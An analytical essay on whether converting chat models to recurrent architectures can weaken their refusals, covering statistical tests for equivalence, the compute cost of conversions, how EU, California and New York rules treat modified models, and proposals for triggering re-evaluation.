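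A test should report results for plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and long conversations separately. If conversion weakened only the student's resistance to jailbreaks, the damage could be hard to see in a combined refusal rate that included thousands of unchanged refusals of plain requests. Harmless prompts also need a separate count, because a new refusal there is a mistake.

### No failures and no significant difference

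A student might also refuse every harmful prompt in the test. This doesn't show that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound of

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the student could still fail on up to 0.3% of similar requests, or 3,000 in a million. Lowering this bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts, also without a failure. The bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so perfect results on plain requests are weak evidence of how the student handles jailbreaks.

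A more common mistake would be to conclude that teacher and student are equally safe because the difference between them is not significant. Suppose the student loses five refusals and gains two on a test of 100 prompts. McNemar's statistic is 9/7, or about 1.3, and the p-value is 0.26, which is not significant. But the confidence interval for the change in the refusal rate runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8, so the test is too small to show whether the student is less safe.

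To show that a student is as safe as its teacher, the developer has to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then show that the true loss is smaller. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple version of this test, which is to declare a margin before running the experiment and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the idea to safety benchmarks, comparing models used directly with the same models inside agent software. With a margin of 2 percentage points, only four of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. In the overall results, one kind of agent software had a statistically significant effect that was still within the margin, so a real difference can be small enough to accept.

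Singh's planning formula gives the number of prompts needed. If $d$ is the share of prompts on which the two models differ and $m$ is the margin, then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}.$$

For a one-sided test of whether the student refuses less, this gives an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference. With $d = 0.05$, as in the example, and a margin of 2 points, the test needs 773 prompts.

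A two-point margin may be too wide for refusals, though. If the teacher fails on 2% of harmful requests, a student that fails on almost 4% would be within the margin despite failing nearly twice as often. A margin of half a point would be more reasonable, but it would need about 12,400 prompts, because making the margin four times smaller requires 16 times as many prompts.

Developers of compressed models rarely do any of this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin set in advance or with the individual answers behind the claim. In a collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 had identical accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of these the compressed model got different questions right than the original. A student with the same refusal rate as its teacher could likewise refuse different requests, which matters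 to anyone who relied on the teacher's particular refusals.

### What the experiment would cost

Testing costs much less than conversion. Suppose each model writes 10,000 answers averaging 500 tokens, enough for several thousand prompts of each kind. That is five million tokens per model, or 0.025% of the 20 billion that Hauzenberger and colleagues used to train each merged student. At 2,000 tokens per second, one GPU would generate them in about 42 minutes. Using a language model as a judge might add tens of dollars. Having people label a few hundred answers to check the judge would probably cost more than all the computing for the test.

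The control is more expensive because it requires another training run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training an eight-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about $10^{21}$ operations. On GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 670 GPU-hours, or $1,300 at $2 per hour. The control would roughly double the cost of that conversion, and each further student with a different share of attention would add a similar amount.

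Goldstein and colleagues' recipe would be much cheaper to study. If cost is proportional to model size, their price for a 72B model implies about $200 for a 7B model, so four levels of attention with three runs each would cost about $2,400. The control would cost almost nothing because the teacher already matches its own probabilities, but for the same reason this version would reveal little about the effect of the training text. A developer who only wants to know whether refusals survived in one existing student could skip the training and test the published weights of the student and its teacher in an afternoon.

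## When do current rules require a converted model to be evaluated again?

None of the main AI laws appears to require testing a converted student's refusals for any of the conversions discussed so far, although such a test could be done in an afternoon. EU rules depend mostly on how much computing a modification used, and conversion uses very little. The laws in California and New York cover only much larger models. But a company that converted its own frontier model (one of the largest and most capable) might have to repeat a full risk assessment before release.

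### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

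Under the EU AI Act, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. Below that threshold, these extra duties apply only if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models or the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

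A person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so a fixed limit would have been stricter for large models.

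If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of the relevant fixed limit. That is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if the original has systemic risk and about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ if it doesn't.

Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to cover only the modification in the documentation, copyright policy and data summary. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. Providers of openly licensed models don't need the documentation or the representative. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the full duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

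### How much compute a conversion uses

Goldstein and colleagues' conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes a good test case, because they modified another developer's model and published their token counts. For a dense transformer, the Commission accepts the approximation

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations go into running the model forward, so a teacher, which does nothing else during distillation, costs about $2 \times P \times D$.

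The usual figure for Qwen2.5's pretraining text is 18 trillion tokens. It fits the statement by Goldstein and colleagues that they needed less than 0.005% of the tokens behind the original models, since 700 million tokens would be 0.005% of 14 trillion. With seven billion parameters, the original training comes to

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

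The student trained on 700 million tokens, and the teacher ran for all but the last 100 million. Together they used

$$(7 \times 10^9) \times \big(6 \times 0.7 \times 10^9 + 2 \times 0.6 \times 10^9\big) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

That is 0.005% of the original training compute, or about 6,700 times less than the one-third threshold. It is probably an overestimate, because only the new recurrent layers train in the first stage. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher but don't specify whether to count the teacher's forward passes. Leaving those passes out would lower the share to 0.004%.

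The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which provide a check. Goldstein and colleagues report 7.25 hours on eight AMD MI300X GPUs for a model of this size. Even if each chip had run at its theoretical peak of about 1.3 quadrillion operations per second throughout, the conversion would have used $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is 0.036% of the compute used to train the original model, and about 1/900 of the threshold.

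Using more text changes the ratio, but using a larger model doesn't, since $P$ appears in both estimates. The table applies the same formulas to three conversions of Qwen2.5. In the last row, the teacher processes all 20 billion tokens, and the estimate includes all four of Hauzenberger and colleagues' experts because the guidelines include the compute used to produce every model in a merger.

| Conversion | Original training | Conversion | Share |
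|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, 7B | $7.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.005% |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 72B | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.005% |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues, merged 7B | $7.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.15% |

A conversion of Qwen2.5 would cross the one-third threshold only if it involved training on about 4.5 trillion tokens with the teacher running throughout, which would defeat the purpose of converting it.

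The fallback threshold is easier to reach. SUPRA, an early conversion method that Goldstein and colleagues include in their comparison, used 100 billion tokens, and one of the models it converted was Mistral-7B. Mistral did not publish how much text it trained that model on. If no one could estimate the amount, the fallback would apply, and the conversion's roughly $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations would be about one-eighth of the threshold.

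Converting a 72B model on 60 billion tokens, again with the teacher running, would exceed the fallback but use only 0.4% of the compute that went into Qwen2.5-72B. Whether the modifier becomes a provider could therefore depend on whether the original developer disclosed a token count.

### What the one-third test leaves open

Goldstein and colleagues did not become the providers of a new general-purpose model under the compute test. Even if they had, they would not have had to evaluate it for systemic risk, because the largest model they converted took about $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which is below the $10^{25}$ threshold. The original developer would have had no such evaluation to repeat either, unless the model had systemic risk for some other reason.

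Compute is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the calculation doesn't show that conversion left the model's behavior unchanged. The Commission reserves the right to judge individual cases. Suppose an open model with systemic risk refused certain requests about biological weapons but helped with them after conversion. One could argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, even though the conversion used very little compute.

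This argument probably would not succeed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer than the guidelines, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers the burden. Someone who relied on that answer would have a good case for not testing the student.

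The original developer may still have some responsibility. The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that the effects of smaller modifications are easier to foresee. A company that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model might therefore have to account for conversion by others in its own assessment. The guidelines don't state this duty explicitly, and it would be hard to fulfill without evidence on how conversion affects refusals.

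### When the original developer converts the model

The one-third test doesn't apply to a provider that converts its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's "lifecycle", and it names distillation, quantization and the merging of weights as examples of why models are hard to tell apart. A converted version would therefore legally be the same model, regardless of how much compute the conversion used. The same applies if an outside team converts the model on the provider's behalf.

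The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to keep the documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a version with most of its attention layers replaced would presumably be such a decision.

The requirements for the same student could therefore differ greatly depending on who made it. If a company converted its own systemic-risk model, its continuing duty to assess risk would cover the conversion. Someone outside the company who downloaded the weights and ran the same recipe would probably have no duty.

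Treating the student as the same model as its teacher can also delay its obligations. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to such a model's whole lifecycle. A provider that converted one of these older models today could argue that the student also has until August 2027.

The rules are less clear for conversions with two parent models. When a student starts from existing weights, its total includes the compute used to train those weights, but not the compute used to train a distillation teacher. For a student like Wang and colleagues' 8B model with a 70B teacher, the total would include the compute used to train the original 8B model and to run the teacher. A student could therefore learn from a teacher well above the $10^{25}$ threshold and remain below it.

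### The EU code for systemic-risk models

A provider of a systemic-risk model can show that it complies by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, so it does not cover any of the conversions above.

Companies that sign it commit to a full risk assessment before they release a model. They identify the risks, analyze each one, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and start again. They must repeat the process if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

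The code doesn't list conversion among its examples of such grounds, but it does list a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", and it gives further post-training as one way this can happen. Propensities, under the code, include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Losing refusals would surely qualify if the case for safety had relied on them. The code also lets companies reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a converted model might need new tests of its refusals but not a new analysis of who might misuse it.

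A company may have trouble telling whether conversion has changed a model. Signatories also run lighter evaluations, often automated, at trigger points they choose themselves, such as stages of development or amounts of training compute. A poor result can lead to a full assessment. A company that included harmful requests in these checks could discover that a converted model had stopped refusing them. If it ran only the usual benchmarks of knowledge and math, it might see small losses of ability and conclude that the converted model was, if anything, less dangerous than the original.

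That conclusion has some support in the code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. To use it, a company compares a model with an already accepted reference model, one risk at a time. The model qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
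- No known difference, including in architecture or safeguards, could be reasonably foreseen to increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk has increased.

Most students would easily meet the benchmark condition, because conversion tends to lower scores. The condition on known differences is harder to meet, because replacing attention is a known difference in architecture and might be foreseen to increase risk. A company could argue that no one has shown that conversion weakens refusals. A regulator could reply that ordinary fine-tuning often does, and that companies have to leave a wider safety margin when they are uncertain. The code doesn't settle this, and both readings seem defensible.

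If a model qualifies for the exemption, the company no longer has to use independent outside evaluators, update its reports every six months or publish a summary of its assessment. It must still assess the model internally. A third party that converted an open model would find the exemption harder to use, because it would need enough information about the original to carry out a full assessment, including details the developer may not have published.

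The code also covers a narrower set of dangers than the refusal tests discussed earlier. Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A student that explained how to blow up a house would be less safe than a teacher that refused, but that alone might not materially change any of these risks.

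### Frontier models in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 1/13 of that amount and training the 7B version about 1/130, so the law doesn't cover these models or their converted students.

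A developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test or define a substantial modification, but these large developers must each publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is substantial.

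Whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind must evaluate a converted model again thus depends first on criteria they write themselves. If a company's criteria cover only gains in dangerous capabilities, it could release a converted model without a new report, since conversion rarely produces such gains. It would have to publish one if its criteria also covered changes in architecture or in how well its safeguards work. The law requires the companies to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about doing so, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

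A company might well convert a model just to make internal work cheaper, and some legal duties still apply to internal use. California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries would cover a converted model only if the company had assessed it.

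It is less clear whether outsiders who convert an open frontier model count as frontier developers. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used" or intends to use, which suggests that only the outsider's own compute matters. But its definition of a frontier model adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical definitions cover them.

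New York came closer to regulating distilled models specifically. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from another frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. This probably would not have covered converted students, because the act defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, and a converted student is about the same size as its teacher.

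Conversion is also too cheap. At Goldstein and colleagues' ratio, converting a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$. That would cost around $7,000 at the GPU speed and price used earlier to estimate the cost of the control. Even at Hauzenberger and colleagues' higher ratio, conversion would cost about $200,000.

Lawmakers then removed the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the earlier text, copies California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and its rule for substantially modified versions. Like California's law, it leaves it to large developers to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. According to Cooley, the amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a requirement for yearly outside audits.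 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These rules could still change. New York's law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, and Cooley notes that the office may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could decide that a change of architecture is always a substantial modification. California's law grants no similar power, but the state must still decide how to implement it, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trust but Verify*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In March 2026, however, the White House was urging Congress to override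 state AI laws, which could remove all of these requirements.

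## Should conversion count as a modification that requires re-evaluation?

Every conversion should probably trigger a short test of refusals, but only a few should require a full safety evaluation. The original model's evaluation usually gives a fair idea of how much harm the converted model could do if it answered every request. It is a poor guide to which requests the converted model will refuse, but a developer can test that with little effort.

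### The argument for testing again

Policy researchers have debated modified models in general, but none of the work discussed here considers conversion to recurrent architectures. The argument below is therefore reconstructed from their reasoning and from the evidence on refusals.

1. A safety evaluation describes how particular weights behave when a particular computation runs them.
2. Conversion changes both the weights and the computation.
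3. Changes like these can weaken refusals while the scores that developers usually publish stay about the same.
4. A teacher's evaluation therefore doesn't cover its student unless someone shows that the two behave alike.

Requiring re-evaluation after every modification would be too strict. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists some changes that can't substantially alter behavior, such as a new storage format or a faster algorithm that gives identical results. Some of the evaluation may also cover software outside the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers, and conversion leaves that software in place.

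A converted student's outputs always differ at least slightly from its teacher's, so conversion isn't one of these harmless changes. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that substantial architectural changes and distillation both generally produce a new model under the EU's AI Act. But they had in mind models developed on a non-transformer design and students smaller than their teachers. A converted student is usually about as large as its teacher and inherits most of its weights, so the case for calling it a new model is weaker. Their concern about distillation, that a student can imitate its teacher and still have different risks, applies to conversion too.

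The claim about refusals has the weakest support. Guo, Chen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can make refusals collapse with little effect on a standard benchmark. Kostelec and colleagues tested written answers and showed that conversion can do damage that such benchmarks miss. Nobody has yet shown a conversion in which refusals collapsed and standard benchmarks missed it. But the argument is only for testing converted models, and a realistic possibility of damage is enough to justify that.

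Other industries put the burden of proof on whoever makes the change. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note that a generic drug's maker must show that the drug is equivalent to the original. They suggest that someone who modifies an AI model could similarly have to show that the modified model still meets safety benchmarks.

Converting a model is like fitting a new part to a certified aircraft. The company that fits the part must show that it is sound and how it affects the whole aircraft. A converted model likewise needs to be evaluated as a whole, as well as layer by layer, because small errors in each recurrent layer can add up.

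### The argument against

Most published students have eight billion parameters or fewer, and anyone can download them. They add little to what a malicious person could already do with stronger models. Williams and colleagues found "surprisingly scarce" evidence of concrete harm from modified models, though they note that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm. They would place duties only on people who modify an already regulated model.

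This is a good reason not to demand an assessment of catastrophic risk for a 7B student, but it is less convincing for everyday harms. A small model could also cause the harm in one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, in which a chatbot gives suicidal advice because its developer left psychological warning signs out of the training.

Another objection is that a student that has lost its refusals by accident gives attackers nothing new, since anyone with the original weights can already remove the refusals by fine-tuning. That seems right about attackers, but a company might adopt the student as a cheaper replacement for the teacher, assume it refuses the same requests, and unintentionally give its customers a less safe model. The objection also fails when a developer converts its own closed model, since outsiders can't freely fine-tune the original.

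Singling out conversion for re-evaluation might also seem arbitrary if other modified models can circulate untested. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and many of these seem to be modified versions of others. Singh found that developers of compressed models publish claims of equivalence without the evidence to support them.

The comparison with fine-tuning is fair, and to be consistent, a rule might well have to require a refusal test for fine-tuned chat models too. Quantization is a weaker precedent, because it keeps the attention layers and usually involves much less training or none. Conversions are also rare, so a rule that covered only them would affect a few research groups and companies, not hundreds of thousands of uploads.

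Cost is a serious objection to a full evaluation. Goldstein and colleagues converted even a 72B model for less than $2,000. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost that much in 20 hours, and a full evaluation could easily take longer. Williams and colleagues warn that such burdens fall hardest on small developers, who might give up or ignore the rules.

The objection is much weaker against a short test, which might cost tens of dollars plus some human checking. The price of a conversion is also an odd basis for deciding how much to test the result, because a cheaply made student that replaces its teacher in a popular app could affect as many people as the teacher did.

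### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

The most persuasive objection to re-evaluation is that a student is rarely more capable than its teacher. If evaluators found that the teacher couldn't give useful help with a biological weapon, they have little reason to repeat the test on a student that is worse at nearly everything. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer some general support for this by observing that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them.

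A rough formula shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests, and its answers to the others have an average usefulness of $k$ to the person asking. The harmful help it gives per request is then

$$H = (1-r)\,k.$$

A teacher with $r = 0.98$ and $k = 1$ gives 0.02. If its student refuses only 90% of requests and gives answers that are a tenth less useful, the result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. By this measure, the student is 4.5 times as harmful as the teacher, even though it is less capable.

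$H$ can't exceed $k$, however often a model refuses. A conclusion that the teacher is safe because $k$ is low therefore carries over to any student that is no more capable, but one based on high $r$ doesn't, because conversion may have weakened the safeguards behind it. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They would consider exempting modified models if the original developer had shown that the model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

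Students are usually no more capable than the models they were converted from, but there are exceptions. Hauzenberger and colleagues' students learned from newer data and beat their teachers on MT-Bench, and Wang and colleagues trained an 8B student with a 70B teacher. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and most of the post-training improvements studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A conversion that ends with fine-tuning on new data could therefore add a capability that the original model lacked.

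Conversion can also increase risk by making a model faster. Suppose a teacher succeeds at some harmful task in 5% of attempts and its student in 4%, but the student runs four times as fast at the same hourly cost. For the price of one attempt with the teacher, a user gets four with the student, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%. The extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. Hauzenberger and colleagues measured speedups that large, but only on long contexts.

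### What should trigger a test

A useful trigger for re-evaluation would be easy to check in advance and would single out changes that could weaken refusals. The table applies four candidate triggers to three cases.

| Trigger | Converting a 7B chat model on web text | Fine-tuning on 100 examples that removes refusals | A new storage format with identical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above a third of the original | No | No | No |
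| Change of architecture | Yes | No | No |
| Measured change in behavior | Probably, because of lost ability | Only if the tests include refusals | No |
| Change in deployment | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use |

Compute is popular with regulators because it is easy to measure. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) described it as an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, but the best one for legal certainty, and called benchmarks too immature. That assessment concerned which models count as general-purpose, and compute is much less suitable for detecting lost refusals. Williams and colleagues point out that a compute threshold misses changes that strip safeguards using little compute.

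Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's one-third compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured assessment of whom a change could harm and how. Someone who modified a model would take on a provider's duties if the scan showed a major risk, even if the change used little compute. This test is better than one based on compute alone, but a developer who thinks of conversion as a way to save memory might find no harm. The scan would work only if the developer already knew that conversion can affect refusals.

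A change of architecture is just as easy to check, since a developer always knows whether they have replaced attention layers. Williams and colleagues object that triggers based on the type of change ignore its extent and go out of date as techniques change. Both criticisms apply here. The trigger would require the same test for a hybrid that keeps most of its attention layers as for a purely recurrent student, and it would miss the damaging 100-example fine-tune. These faults are tolerable if the trigger leads only to a test that requires few resources.

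Measured behavior is the most direct trigger. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined it in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, though their conclusions don't represent the Commission's position. Their preferred method gives the original model and the modified one a score in each of several broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

$$d = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|.$$

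The modified model could count as new if $d$ exceeds a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers. This would work badly for conversion. A student that lost half a point in each of four areas would have a distance of 2, even if it refused exactly the same requests as its teacher. A student that no longer refused any request but kept all its abilities would have a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a measure that includes propensities to future work.

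They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, with a measure called CAPA. It takes the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ and corrects for the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The standard version compares probabilities on multiple-choice questions, the kind of test on which QRWKV6 looked almost as good as its teacher. The formula could also compare refusals. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful prompts, the teacher refused 98%, the student refused 96%, and they agreed on 95%. Chance agreement would be 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.942, so $\kappa$ is only about 0.14. The models mostly fail on different prompts, which isn't apparent from the raw agreement of 95%. But $\kappa$ would be the same if teacher and student changed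 places, so it can't show which one is safer, as a trigger for safety tests must.

Using behavior as the trigger is also circular, because someone has to test the student to find out whether it needs testing. The European Commission says the work behind the Joint Research Centre's studies informed its guidelines, but the guidelines use compute as their indicative criterion.

A student should be tested again when it enters a product, even if it passed a test on release, because replacing the teacher can affect other parts of the product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk and others use that estimate to suggest anesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate, but the other systems could get worse because their developers had validated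 them on the old estimates. Replacing a teacher with its student could similarly make a filter less reliable if a company had tuned it on the teacher's answers. But deployment can't be the only trigger for re-evaluation, because people download models for uses that the converter never sees.

### A graded approach

These triggers work better in sequence. A change of architecture could trigger a short paired test, and the measured change in refusals could then determine whether the student needs further testing. This proposal is also a reconstruction, but most of its parts have precedents. Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models, with lighter duties for minor changes. Williams and colleagues describe how aviation regulators distinguish minor from major modifications and may require a new certificate for the most extensive ones.

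The short test would be the paired comparison described earlier, with an acceptable loss set in advance. A full evaluation would follow if the student failed or if the teacher was high-risk, meaning that its original evaluation had relied on refusals to control a dangerous capability. With a high-risk teacher, even a small loss could matter, and a short test might miss it.

The rule needs an "inconclusive" outcome as well as pass and fail. With the two-point margin and 773 prompts in the earlier example, the test would fail to show that a student was as safe as its teacher one time in five, even if the two were exactly equally safe. An inconclusive result should lead to a larger paired test, because sending all those students to a full evaluation would be wasteful. Starting with about 1,070 prompts would reduce the rate of inconclusive results for equally safe students to one in ten.

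A small open model that clearly failed wouldn't need a catastrophic-risk assessment either. Its developer could try to restore the lost refusals by training the student to match the original on harmful prompts, then retest it on new ones. If the repair didn't work, the developer could withhold the student or publish it with the test results and a clear warning.

A full evaluation of a student converted from a high-risk teacher can reuse some of the teacher's results. CERRE notes that under the EU's guide to product rules, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. CERRE was writing about high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, but the principle is sensible here too. An analysis of who might misuse the teacher would mostly still apply, and so would a finding that it lacked some dangerous ability, if the student had gained no new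 abilities. Tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance would have to be repeated.

A developer who expected to convert a model could also plan for this in the original evaluation and test both versions together, but the student would have to be finished first. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much further training will change a model's behavior, and they doubt one will appear soon.

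Some conversions might eventually not need even the short test. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest applying a type of modification at several strengths to a set of models, measuring how their behavior changes, and checking whether the strength predicts the change. For conversion, researchers could vary the share of attention layers replaced and the amount of training text. If hybrids that kept half their attention layers always refused the requests that the original models refused, such hybrids could become exempt from the test.

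### Who would run the tests

Whoever converts the model is best placed to run the short test. They have both models, know what they changed, and can repair the student before anyone uses it. They also have a reason to want a good result, so they should publish the individual answers for others to check.

The original developer is less well placed, although current EU rules may leave the responsibility there. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the compute threshold. Orrick reads this as suggesting that the original provider is, even though whoever modified the model has no duty to tell them. The firm advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. That is harder with open models, because a provider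 that adds too many restrictions could lose the Act's exemptions for open licenses.

The original developer could help by publishing a set of test prompts with the teacher's answers. The converter would then have to run only the student, with the same settings used for the teacher. Some prompts should stay private, since a converter could otherwise train on them and pass without preserving much of the teacher's behavior.

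Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could ask for the re-evaluation result when someone uploads a converted model and display it on the model's page. The sites could often detect a conversion from the file that lists a model's layers. Hacker and Holweg want hosts to take some responsibility for safe use, much as online platforms do for content, while Williams and colleagues leave the role of hosts to further research. Requiring hosts to run every test themselves would be excessive, at least for small models.

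A company that deploys the student should repeat the test with its own system prompt and filters, especially for rules that must hold through a long conversation. For a high-risk teacher, an outside evaluator should check the results, because the developer would have a lot of money at stake.

The short test should be mandatory. Under the scheme Williams and colleagues sketch, people who modify a regulated model take on duties if they significantly alter its safeguards "intentionally or knowingly", or have other reasons to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. A converter who never tests refusals may not know that conversion has changed them, and could use that ignorance to avoid the duties.
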